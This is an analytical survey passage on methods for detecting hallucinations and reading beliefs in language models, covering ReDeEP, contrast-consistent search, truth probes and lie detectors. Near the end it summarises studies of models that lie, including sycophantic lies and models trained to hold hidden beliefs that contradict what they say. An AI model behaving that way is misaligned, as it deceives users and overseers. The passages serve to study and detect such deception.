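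Sun and colleagues propose that hallucinations have two causes. Information that the model's "copying heads" pick up from the documents it is given fails to reach the answer, and feed-forward networks in the later layers add too much stored knowledge. Suppose a document names a company's new chief executive, but the model learned the old one's name in training. On this account, the model writes the old name because its stored knowledge outweighs what it copied.

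ReDeEP has one score for each cause. To compute the external context score for a head and an answer token, it takes the 10% of document tokens that the head weights most heavily and averages their final hidden states. It then measures the cosine similarity between this average, $e$, and the answer token's own final hidden state, $x$:

$$E = \frac{e \cdot x}{\|e\|\,\|x\|}$$

The similarity is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Sun and colleagues take a low similarity as a sign that the model is not using the text the head selected.

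The parametric knowledge score relies on the logit lens, a technique that converts a hidden state partway through the model into probabilities for the next token. ReDeEP does this just before and just after a feed-forward network. It then measures how much the probabilities changed with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. If $P$ is the result, the hallucination score for a token is

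$$\alpha \sum P - \beta \sum E$$

where the first sum covers selected feed-forward networks, the second covers selected heads, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive. The score for an answer is the average over its tokens.

The theory fixes the sign of each term, which HalluGuard's derivation did not. But it doesn't specify how many heads and networks to include or how to weight them, and Sun and colleagues chose these settings using labelled data. For Llama-3-8B, the token version used three heads and 30 feed-forward networks on RAGTruth, but only one of each on Dolly, a collection of summaries, questions and information-extraction tasks. The model has 32 layers, so the 30 networks must include some from earlier layers.

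A second version of ReDeEP scores passages instead of tokens. It uses attention weights to match each passage of the answer with a passage of the source, then compares the two with a separate text encoder. With Llama-2-7B, this version had an AUROC of 0.79 on Dolly, compared with 0.69 for the token version. But the encoder compares only the text and doesn't use the model's copying heads. Matching each answer passage with the most similar source passage, without using attention, would show how much the attention weights contribute.

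### Do the interventions support the mechanism?

Sun and colleagues first compared hallucinated and truthful answers from Llama-2-7B and found that 1,006 of its 1,024 attention heads had a higher average external context score on the truthful ones. The difference tended to be larger for heads that copy more (a correlation of 0.41), as the theory predicts. But the difference could also appear in nearly every head because truthful answers resemble the source more closely.

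They then replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random noise and, in a separate test, multiplied the output of five feed-forward networks by ten. Both changes reduced the probability of truthful answers more than the same changes to neighbouring heads or networks did. This is good evidence that the selected components matter for producing truthful answers, but weaker evidence that they cause hallucinations, because an intervention can also make a true answer less probable by making the model write nonsense.

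A better test is to change the components in the opposite direction and see whether false answers stop. Sun and colleagues came close to this with AARF, a companion method to ReDeEP. Whenever ReDeEP's score for a token exceeds a threshold, AARF strengthens the copying heads and weakens the feed-forward networks. GPT-4o rated the resulting answers somewhat more truthful than those of the unmodified models. The comparison did not include the same changes to other heads and networks, so the improvement may not depend on the components the theory names.

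Another result complicates the first half of the theory. In 77.5% of the hallucinations examined, the heads had attended to the relevant part of the source, so the model must have lost the information later. Sun and colleagues suggest that other heads may suppress the copied information, but this is a conjecture, so the step where most of the failures seem to occur still has no confirmed explanation.

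### How pooling tasks inflates the AUROC

RAGTruth combines question answering, news summaries and descriptions of businesses that models write from structured data. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska and colleagues tested ReDeEP's token version on each task separately. They also tested a rule based only on the task, which labels every business description hallucinated and every other answer correct. The table gives AUROCs.

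| Model | ReDeEP, pooled | Business descriptions | Question answering | Summaries | Task-only rule, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.71 or 0.73 |

(The paper gives two figures for the last entry.)

The rule works because hallucinations are much more common in the business descriptions. For Llama-2-7B, annotators found them in 86% of the descriptions, 52% of the answers to questions and 46% of the summaries. The rule also did about as well as two trained probes from Sun and colleagues' comparison: SAPLMA (0.70) and the semantic entropy probe (0.71).

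To see how pooling produces such results, suppose 90 of 100 answers in task A are hallucinated and 30 of 100 in task B. A detector scores every A answer 1 and every B answer 0. Within each task all answers tie, so the AUROC is 0.50. The pooled data contain 120 hallucinated and 80 correct answers, which make 9,600 pairs. The detector ranks 6,300 pairs correctly (a hallucinated A answer with a correct B answer) and 300 incorrectly (a hallucinated B answer with a correct A answer). The other 3,000 pairs come from within a task and tie. Counting ties as half, the pooled AUROC is 7,800/9,600, or 0.81.

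Pooled AUROC can be high even when a detector does worse than chance on every task. If the detector's AUROC were 0.40 within each task but it still scored every A answer above every B answer, its pooled AUROC would be 0.78.

The task is very easy to recognise from a model's hidden states. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a linear probe on the final hidden state to tell whether the prompt contained structured data, and it reached an AUROC of 1.0. ReDeEP isn't trained to recognise tasks, but its attention heads and feed-forward networks are chosen to maximise a score pooled across tasks, which can favour those whose activity differs between tasks.

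ReDeEP does seem to have some ability to detect hallucinations within tasks, since its AUROC averages about 0.57 over the nine combinations in the table. The 0.40 for business descriptions is imprecise because few of them are correct. Someone who handles several tasks might also want higher scores for answers from the riskier ones, but software can identify the task from the prompt without a theory of copying heads.

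Sun and colleagues also report identical figures for Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, to four decimal places on each dataset, for four simpler detectors, including average token probability and SelfCheckGPT. This is probably a copying error, so their detector's lead over those four on the larger model is unreliable.

### Tuning on one dataset and testing on another

Dubanowska and colleagues also tested whether ReDeEP's settings transfer between datasets. With Llama-3-8B, its AUROC on Dolly was 0.62 when they chose the settings on Dolly and 0.50 when they chose them on RAGTruth. Its pooled AUROC on RAGTruth fell less, from 0.75 when they chose the settings on RAGTruth to 0.72 when they chose them on Dolly. This smaller drop is weak evidence of transfer because differences between tasks account for much of the pooled AUROC.

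On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, ReDeEP had an AUROC of 0.52 with Llama-2-7B and 0.59 with Llama-3-8B, whether its settings came from SQuAD or RAGTruth. It lost nothing in transfer only because it barely worked on SQuAD even with settings from SQuAD. Linear probes trained on SQuAD reached 0.69 and 0.70.

With Llama-2-7B, linear probes also beat ReDeEP on all three RAGTruth tasks, reaching AUROCs of 0.66 for business descriptions, 0.69 for questions and 0.64 for summaries. With Llama-3-8B, the probe was far ahead on questions (0.88 compared with 0.60) but slightly behind on the other two tasks. These figures come from the best-performing layer, which favours the probes.

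The linear probes transferred no better than ReDeEP. When Dubanowska and colleagues trained them on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, the AUROCs were 0.51 and 0.50. This may exaggerate the failure, because many of the probes' figures match what one would get by computing the AUROC from yes-or-no verdicts instead of scores. If a probe's scores all rise above the cut-off on new data, it flags every answer, and this method gives it 0.5 even if it ranks the answers perfectly. SAPLMA's figures do not show this pattern, yet it reached only 0.55 on SQuAD with Llama-2-7B and between 0.46 and 0.65 when transferred between RAGTruth tasks. Poor transfer is therefore well supported, although some of the simpler probes may have ranked answers better than their AUROCs indicate.

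The paper recommends comparing every detector with a rule based on features of the dataset, and tuning each detector on one dataset and testing it on another, even when it needs no training labels. It also recommends checking whether a detector handles negation, which some truth probes do not.

### Features for known and unknown entities

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for components with a narrower function than ReDeEP's, ones that indicate that a model recognises the person or thing in a question. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that approximate a hidden state as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction in the space of hidden states, and people can often describe what activates it.

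Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They then looked for features that were active on one group but not the other. They ranked each feature by how well it separated the two groups on its worst entity type, so that only general features would rank high. One of these features is active on "12 Angry Men" and another on the made-up title "20 Angry Men".

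Their interventions are more informative than ReDeEP's. In the chat version of the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could also make it refuse to answer about a famous basketball player. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals slightly, and in one example the model then invented facts about a player who does not exist. Random features served as a control.

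The researchers also found that these features act partly through attention. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature reduced attention to the entity's name in the later heads that normally retrieve facts about it. The effects on refusals were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

These experiments record a component, suppress it and stimulate it, which are the three kinds of experiment Craver and colleagues call for. But they explain refusal best. A feature for unknown names also can't be expected to catch errors about entities the model recognises, such as a wrong release date for a famous film.

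To predict errors, Ferrando and colleagues searched separately for features that differed between right and wrong answers. The best one in an earlier chat model, Gemma 2B, had an AUROC of 0.73 on held-out questions. It is also active on news text about undisclosed or uncertain facts, such as a fire still under investigation, which suggests it represents something general. However, the test questions used the same templates and entity types as the training questions, so the result does not measure transfer to a different dataset.

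Interpretable features do not necessarily make better inputs for a detector. Dubanowska and colleagues trained probes on sparse-autoencoder features from Llama-2-7B and compared them with probes on ordinary hidden states. The sparse-autoencoder probes had a slightly higher AUROC on RAGTruth's questions (0.71 versus 0.69), but slightly lower AUROCs on its business descriptions (0.64 versus 0.66), its summaries (0.62 versus 0.64) and SQuAD (0.67 versus 0.69).

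### Hallucination neurons and attention heads

Gao and colleagues reported in 2025 that fewer than 0.1% of the neurons in a model's feed-forward networks could predict its hallucinations. They also found that scaling these neurons' activity changed how often the model hallucinated, which is evidence that the neurons help cause hallucination. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, used the same method to train separate classifiers on general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code. Across five models, the classifiers' average AUROC was 0.783 on the domain they were trained on and 0.563 on the other domains.

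The result shows that a classifier fitted to one of these domains does not carry over to the rest. Vaddi and Vaddi go further and conclude that different domains involve different hallucination neurons, but the classifiers could also have failed because the same neurons need different weights. Even within a domain, retraining a classifier with a different random seed changed which neurons it selected, and the two versions shared on average only 47% of the neurons that either had selected.

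The domains also involve different tasks. In the finance data, the model classifies the sentiment of a sentence, and in the code data it decides whether a program has a security flaw. The experiment counts every wrong label as a hallucination, but misclassifying a sentence has little in common with inventing a birthplace, so a correct theory of how models invent facts could still fail this test.

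The attention heads selected for detection also vary across datasets. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) trained probes on how far each head's attention differs from an even spread. No head was selected for all four datasets, and none was shared by all three model families.

Even causal findings from one prompt may not carry over to another. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) examined attention heads that passed three tests: the model needed them, researchers could read the relevant information from them, and restoring their activity repaired the answer to the same prompt. Passing these tests did not guarantee that moving the heads' activity to another prompt would reproduce the computation there. The valid results come only from Qwen models.

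In *FlashAttention with Statistics*, Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on how well attention-based detectors transfer. They had Qwen3-8B read sources, questions and finished answers from six datasets, then tuned each detector on five datasets and tested it on the sixth. The table shows AUROCs for three detectors. INTRYGUE adjusts an entropy score using induction heads, which help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. RAUQ also uses attention heads but needs no fitting. Lookback Lens measures how much attention goes to the source.

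| Test dataset | INTRYGUE | RAUQ | Lookback Lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| CovidQA | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| PubMedQA | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| FinanceBench | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| DROP | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| HaluEval | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.53 |

Volodichev and colleagues conclude that INTRYGUE and RAUQ transfer, because their scores hardly depend on which dataset was used to choose their settings. INTRYGUE has only one setting to choose, the number of induction heads, and RAUQ has none. But a detector can meet this test and still fail to detect errors on some datasets. INTRYGUE is excellent on HaluEval and useless on FinanceBench, whichever dataset is used to choose its setting.

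On DROP, INTRYGUE tended to give correct answers higher scores than hallucinated ones. DROP questions often require counting or arithmetic, so the right answer may not appear in the passage. Copying would then be a poor sign of correctness, which plausibly explains the reversal. The reversal itself is uncertain, because each dataset had only about 150 test answers and the margin of error was typically 0.09. The Lookback Lens results are also a weak test of the original method, because Volodichev and colleagues averaged at most ten attention heads instead of training a probe on all of them.

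### Detecting errors with a different model

If a detector measures how a model went wrong while writing, it should matter which model's activity the detector uses. In *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) trained classifiers on the internal activity of a second model as it read each finished answer together with its source. The classifiers' inputs included counterparts of both ReDeEP scores. On RAGTruth, the classifiers had AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.84 across seven reading models with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters. ReDeEP's token version had an AUROC of 0.73 on answers from Llama-2-7B.

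This comparison pools three tasks and answers from six models, so it has the same problem as ReDeEP's results. Hallucination rates in the 18 combinations of task and model range from 4% for GPT-4's answers to questions to 95% for Llama-2-13B's business descriptions. If the combinations are equal in size, the rates Dubanowska and colleagues report imply an AUROC of about 0.84 for a rule that uses only the task and the model that wrote the answer. The readers do not receive the writer's name, but models differ in style and length, and the classifiers' inputs include the length of the answer relative to the source.

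Singh and colleagues argue that their results do not depend on which model wrote the answers, and they report an AUROC for each of the six models. But their processed data did not record which model wrote each answer, so they used synthetic groups, which cannot show whether the results depend on the model. The classifiers also use word overlap with the source and the output of HHEM, a separate hallucination detector that works on text. Some of their success may therefore come from these inputs rather than from the reader's activations.

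On AggreFact, which Singh and colleagues kept out of training, the AUROCs were 0.73 to 0.77, well above chance, but between six and nine of the signals reversed direction, depending on the reader. The strength of the feed-forward outputs, the counterpart of ReDeEP's parametric knowledge score, reversed in every reader. Singh and colleagues attribute the reversals to the length of AggreFact's sources, which averaged about 3,000 characters, whereas they had cut the training sources to 1,200. All seven readers' balanced accuracy was 5 to 8 percentage points below that of MiniCheck, a model trained to check claims against documents.

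Volodichev and colleagues provide better evidence that a separate reader can detect errors. They used only the question-answering part of RAGTruth, so a probe could not score well just by recognising the task. Linear probes on the hidden states of Qwen3 readers had AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.87, and the smallest reader, with 0.6 billion parameters, did about as well as the largest. When they asked the smallest model directly whether an answer was hallucinated, its AUROC was only 0.47. A larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, reached 0.91 when asked directly, better than any of the probes.

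They also filtered HaluBench, the benchmark that contains the six datasets in the table. On the unfiltered version, a classifier given only the words of the answer, without the source, had an AUROC of 0.84. After filtering, probes on hidden states reached 0.79 to 0.85, and adding attention features raised this range to 0.81 to 0.88, so attention can add useful information to hidden states. But these probes were trained and tested on the same benchmark, so their scores don't measure transfer.

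Separate models can also detect unsupported answers by reading them, so a detector's AUROC is weaker evidence for a mechanism in the model that wrote the answer. Whether a document supports an answer depends on the two texts, and a model that reads both can respond to a mismatch whatever caused it. This fits the earlier finding that probes lose little performance when they read answers written by other models. Copying failures may still cause hallucinations, but ReDeEP's ability to detect unsupported answers is poor evidence that they do.

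When a question comes without a source, however, the answer depends on what the particular model has learned. A second model that reads the answer may have been trained differently and recognise a basketball player whom the first does not. The entity features that Ferrando and colleagues found could therefore carry information that the second model lacks.

Researchers could compute ReDeEP's scores twice for the same answers, once with the model that wrote them and once with a different model of similar ability, and compare the AUROCs within each task. If the AUROCs were equal, the scores would probably be measuring a mismatch between texts. If the original model did better, and still did better on a new dataset with the same heads, networks and weights, the theory about its inner workings would explain some of the detector's success.

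## Can logical consistency identify what a model takes to be true?

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) depends on the law of logic that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false, whereas ReDeEP depends on a theory of how language models work. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed CCS as a way to find out what a model takes to be true from its hidden states, without using labels or relying on what the model writes. If a model answers "yes" to a question and CCS gives "yes" a probability of 0.1, a detector could flag the answer.

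### How the method works

CCS writes out a question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". It runs the language model on both texts and records the hidden state at the last token of each. The two states differ because the texts end in different words and because one text is true and the other false. To remove the effect of the different words, CCS subtracts the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state from every "No" state.

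A linear probe then turns the two hidden states into probabilities of being true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No". Training looks for the weights that minimise this loss, averaged over all the questions:

$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could make this term zero by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to zero.

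| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Swapping $p^+$ and $p^-$ leaves every loss in the table unchanged, so the theory does not determine whether a high number means true or false. Burns and colleagues calculated accuracy both ways and kept the higher figure. With this rule, random guesses on a test set of 400 questions would average about 52% accuracy.

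In 2022, the results were promising. Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted so that each option came up equally often, and 83.7% for a classifier trained on labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead one model, UnifiedQA, by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of its own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. They argued that CCS works because truth has consistency properties that "few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy".

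### Any yes-or-no feature can minimise the loss

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proved that this argument fails. If $h$ is any feature that is either 0 or 1 for each question, a probe that outputs $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$ makes both terms of the loss zero, the lowest possible value.

For example, let $h$ be 1 if the question has an odd number of words and 0 otherwise. "Are cats mammals?" has three, so $p^+$ is 1 and $p^-$ is 0. The consistency loss is $[1 - (1 - 0)]^2 = 0$, and the confidence loss is $\min(1, 0)^2 = 0$. The probe's output is "yes", which happens to be right. Its output for "Can penguins fly?" is also "yes", which is wrong, and the loss is again zero.

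Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so a second theorem covers the probabilities in between. It uses a corrected confidence loss that treats probabilities near 1 the same as those near 0. If a probe outputs 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No", subtracting each number from 1 gives 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the answer but leaves the loss at 0.02. This works for any selection of questions, so for every probe and any set of answers, there is another probe that gives those answers with the same loss.

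The theorems show that these probes exist, but not that training will find them. A linear probe is also more restricted than the theorems assume. If a direction in the hidden states represents only the number of words, the "Yes" and "No" texts get the same value along it, which the consistency loss penalises. The probe needs a direction that combines the number of words with the answer, which a model may not have. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether distracting features cause trouble in practice.

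### Planted distractors

Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to about 50%. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, identified the added word perfectly. A classifier trained on labels still worked well, so the hidden states did contain the information about the reviews.

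In a more realistic test, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the random word with a character's opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". CCS then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This doesn't prove that the probe had found a representation of Alice's beliefs. As they acknowledge, it might only have been detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice. The prompt also said that everyone copies Alice's answers, which makes her opinion a good guide to how the text will continue.

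A third experiment avoided both problems. Its prompt said that Alice dislikes capitalism and gives wrong answers about companies, but did not state her answer to the question being tested. Nearly half of the CCS probes still gave the answer Alice would give to questions about companies, but did well on other topics.

### Adding the word "not"

In a simpler test, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*) trained SAPLMA-style probes on hidden states from LLaMA 30b, then tested them on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the range of accuracies over three layers.

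| Test sentences | Trained on other topics, without added negations | Trained on these facts un-negated, plus negations from the other topic |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | – |
| Negated scientific facts | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Company facts | 72–77% | – |
| Negated company facts | 43–56% | 57–63% |

A probe that ignored "not" completely would give each negated sentence the same label as the original, so its accuracy on the scientific facts would fall from about 81% to 19%. The probes actually scored 37%, which suggests that they took some account of negation, but not enough. Training on examples of negation helped only modestly.

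CCS should have had an advantage here because it was trained on sentences paired with their negations. Its loss was low, at 0.013 or less, but its accuracy was only between 50% and 57%. In two of the three layers, it had learned to recognise the word "not". In the last layer, it gave ordinary sentences an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04. These values are close to 0 and 1 and add up to about one, which keeps the loss low, but only about half of the ordinary sentences were true.

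Subtracting the group averages was supposed to prevent this, and it does stop a linear probe from separating the two groups by their averages. But these figures come from a small nonlinear network, which can use other differences between the groups. Levinstein and Herrmann report similar outcomes for the other versions they tried. Still, the failure is stronger evidence against the idea that a low loss indicates truth than against linear CCS.

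### Would more laws of logic help?

Ten unrelated yes-or-no questions have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible sets of answers, and all of them satisfy the rule about negation. Burns and colleagues point out that adding the rule that "A and B" is true exactly when A and B are both true would settle which of a probe's two labels means "true". Suppose a probe marks "cats are mammals" true, "penguins can fly" false and the combined statement false. Reversing all three marks would break the rule, because the combined statement would be marked true while "cats are mammals" was marked false.

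But all 1,024 sets of answers to the original questions would remain possible, because each can be extended consistently to every combination of those questions. Logic determines how the truth of a complex sentence depends on its parts, but not which simple sentences are true. The axiom behind CCS is correct and rules out some probes, but it can't identify the one that tracks truth.

A consistent person's beliefs would also pass every test of logic. Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to represent the beliefs of many people and groups, because this helps the models predict what those people write. Burns has suggested that there may be few enough of these truth-like features to list them and pick out the model's own, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are so few.

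One of Levinstein and Herrmann's examples, a probe that detects whether a sentence is "true and commonly believed", is less convincing. If a sentence is true but not commonly believed, neither it nor its negation has this property. A probe that tested both sentences for the property would output two zeros and have a consistency loss of 1. The example works only if the probe uses a different rule for the negated sentence.

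### Standards for calling a hidden state a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, later proposed four requirements, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on questions whose answers the model should know.
- **Coherence:** it obeys logic, works for combinations of sentences, and does not change when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning.
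- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading it works across subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it, in the way one would expect of a belief, to decide what to write.

The cruder distractors fail these tests. The "Banana" feature is right only half the time, and its output for the same review changes when the last word does. The "not" detector also fails on accuracy, and it fails on coherence because it would classify "seven is not smaller than two" and "seven is at least two" differently.

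An expert's opinions are harder to exclude. Suppose Alice is right about everything that researchers can check, has consistent beliefs and knows about many subjects. A representation of her opinions would meet the first three requirements, and might meet the fourth whenever the model is writing in her voice. Researchers could try prompts that have nothing to do with Alice, but the model may still imitate another knowledgeable writer. To tell her beliefs from the truth, researchers would need questions that she gets wrong and to which they know the right answer.

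The standards therefore identify beliefs better than consistency does, but using them gives up CCS's main attraction, which is that it works without labelled answers. Checking accuracy requires labels, and so does checking use if the test is whether changing the representation makes the model's answers worse.

### Attempts to repair the method

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed each term of the CCS loss in turn. On five datasets where CCS works well with Llama-2-7B, the confidence term alone gave average accuracies of 81% to 100%, while the consistency term alone gave 60% to 70%. The logical axiom therefore contributed less to accuracy than the term added to prevent a trivial solution.

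They explain this by how much hidden states vary in different directions. In directions with little variation, every probability is close to 0.5, so every pair looks consistent. The confidence term pushes the probe towards directions with more variation, and in these datasets the largest variation often corresponds to truth. Schouten and Bloem instead look for directions in which the two members of a pair cancel out relative to the total variation. This problem has an exact solution that doesn't depend on random starting weights, and its accuracy is similar to that of CCS. The method can show when a dataset contains several competing features, but not which of them is truth.

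*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) instead improves the normalisation by grouping similar pairs and subtracting the averages within each group. If the "Banana" and "Shed" reviews form separate groups, this removes the average effect of the added word. The most prominent remaining feature may still be something other than truth.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS and related methods on newer Llama 3.1 models. When a character in the prompt agreed with a randomly chosen solution to a maths problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by over 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points. On political statements, most methods tracked whether a statement leaned left or right, even when the prompt asked whether it was factually correct.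 Combining CCS with labelled examples from an easier task helped only in some cases. The researchers also tried cluster normalisation on part of the data, and it did not change their conclusions.

### Does a truth direction hold across topics and phrasings?

Newer results on negation are more encouraging. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that failures with negation depend more on the language model than on the probe. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that they also depend on the layer. Its probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". From the fourth layer on, they were nearly perfect on similar sentences. But between the fourth and tenth layers, their AUROC on negated sentences was close to 0, which means they almost always ranked false sentences above true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind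 of probe handled negation well.

The choice of layer can't explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, because they used layers near the end of the model. The difference might instead come from their older model, more varied sentences or nonlinear probes.

The truth direction also depends on phrasing. Adding "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual sentence produced a direction almost perpendicular to the original. Directions learned under differently worded instructions were much more similar to each other, so asking the model to judge a sentence may produce a more stable signal than having it read one.

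Varied training data can also help. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, linear probes trained with labels on one kind of truth, such as definitions or facts about fictional worlds, transferred well to four other kinds. But their AUROC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which Llama-3.3-70B changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the kinds together worked on all of them, so a general direction did exist.

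That direction meets the uniformity requirement but seems to fail the use requirement. When the experimenters shifted the model's hidden states along it, the model became slightly worse at preferring correct answers, whereas shifting them along directions specific to one kind of truth made it better. The model may therefore not rely on the representation that works best as a general detector.

### Which hallucinations could a belief detector catch?

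Even a perfect reading of a model's beliefs would miss misconceptions, because the model would take those false answers to be true. A model that has never learned a fact may also have no belief about it. CCS is particularly unsuited to this second case because its loss rewards confidence. If a probe gives "Yes" 0.6 and "No" 0.4, its loss is 0.16. Changing these outputs to 0.99 and 0.01 reduces the loss to 0.0001, however unsure the model is.

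Canavan and colleagues saw similar overconfidence when they mixed maths solutions with political value judgements that have no agreed answer. Scores from every method without full labels varied nearly as much on the value judgements as on the maths. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) proposes probes with more than two classes, so that not every statement has to be classified as true or false.

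A belief detector is best suited to errors in which a model writes something that conflicts with what it has learned, for instance to please a user or play a character. Current probes, including those trained with labels, are unreliable on such errors. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight probes tested failed to flag the falsehoods, especially in comparisons between right and wrong answers from the same character.

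In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said, and checked those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Every detector based on hidden states or token probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that had been told to lie. A language model that read the written reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the comparison favours it because Cooney selected beliefs that were visible in that reasoning.

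## Do ideas borrowed from physics, neuroscience and geometry add anything?

Contrast-consistent search starts from a fact about truth, while other detectors start from theories about brains, heat or the shape of networks. Their designers have to show which parts of those theories apply to a language model, and whether the detector works because of those parts.

### Predictive coding and the information bottleneck

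Predictive coding is a theory in neuroscience. It holds that the brain constantly predicts what its senses will report and adjusts itself to reduce the errors. The information bottleneck is a principle for compressing data: keep whatever helps to predict a target and discard the rest. Formally, it chooses a summary $T$ of an input $X$ that minimises

$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y)$$

where $Y$ is the target, $I$ is mutual information and $\beta$ sets how much predicting the target matters. Bhatt (2026), in *Predictive Coding and Information Bottleneck for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, draws on both ideas to detect answers that a supplied document does not support.

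The signal from predictive coding, called uptake, compares the model's probabilities for an answer $A$ to a question $Q$ with and without the document $C$:

$$U = D_{KL}\big(P(A \mid Q, C)\,\|\,P(A \mid Q)\big)$$

In practice, Bhatt measures uptake as the change in the answer's log-probability when the document is supplied. If the document raises the answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.8, uptake is about 2.1. An invented answer should depend little on the document, so its uptake should be low.

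Bhatt takes a signal called stress from the information bottleneck. To compute it, Bhatt paraphrases each claim in the answer and measures how much the paraphrase changes an entailment model's estimate of whether the document supports the claim. Two further signals are conflict, the highest probability that a paraphrase contradicts the answer, and rationalization, the word overlap between several explanations of why a claim is true.

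Bhatt uses little of either theory beyond the idea that a supported claim should survive rewording. Uptake reasonably measures how much the document changed the model's prediction, but an ordinary language model does not repeatedly revise its predictions until the error is small. Bhatt also does not calculate a compressed summary or the mutual information between a summary and a target.

The analogies also conflict over what high uptake indicates. Bhatt adds a thermodynamic interpretation in which a hallucination is a high-energy state and uptake measures the "work" needed to reach it. High uptake would then indicate a hallucination, whereas under predictive coding it indicates a factual answer. Neither interpretation handles cases where the model already gives the correct answer a high probability without the document. If the document raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.95 to 0.99,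 uptake is only 0.04, although the document supports the answer.

Stress has a different weakness. If the entailment model gives both a claim and its paraphrase a 1% chance of being supported, stress is zero, even though the claim is almost certainly unsupported. The obvious heuristic is to use the 1% directly, but Bhatt does not report how well that works.

Bhatt tested the signals on 200 items from HaluBench, half of them hallucinated. A fixed, theory-guided combination had an AUROC of 0.80. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 0.83 on the basic signals and 0.87 with three extra features. Rationalization did not help, because the model explained false claims as consistently as true ones. A plain average of the signals scored 0.48. Bhatt takes this low score as evidence that the signals interact as the theory implies. A simpler explanation is that uptake and stress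 cancel out in an average unless one is reversed, because high uptake is supposed to indicate a correct answer and high stress a wrong one.

Two hundred items are too few to separate most of these figures. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.80 on 100 hallucinated and 100 correct answers has a 95% margin of error of about 0.06. Comparing detectors on the same items is more precise, because chance affects both in similar ways, but the difference between 0.80 and 0.83 would still be statistically significant only if the errors in the two estimates had a correlation above about 0.9. For 0.80 and 0.87, a correlation of about 0.35 would be enough. The supervised figures may also be too high, since Bhatt gives 200 as the number of both training and test examples and doesn't describe a split.

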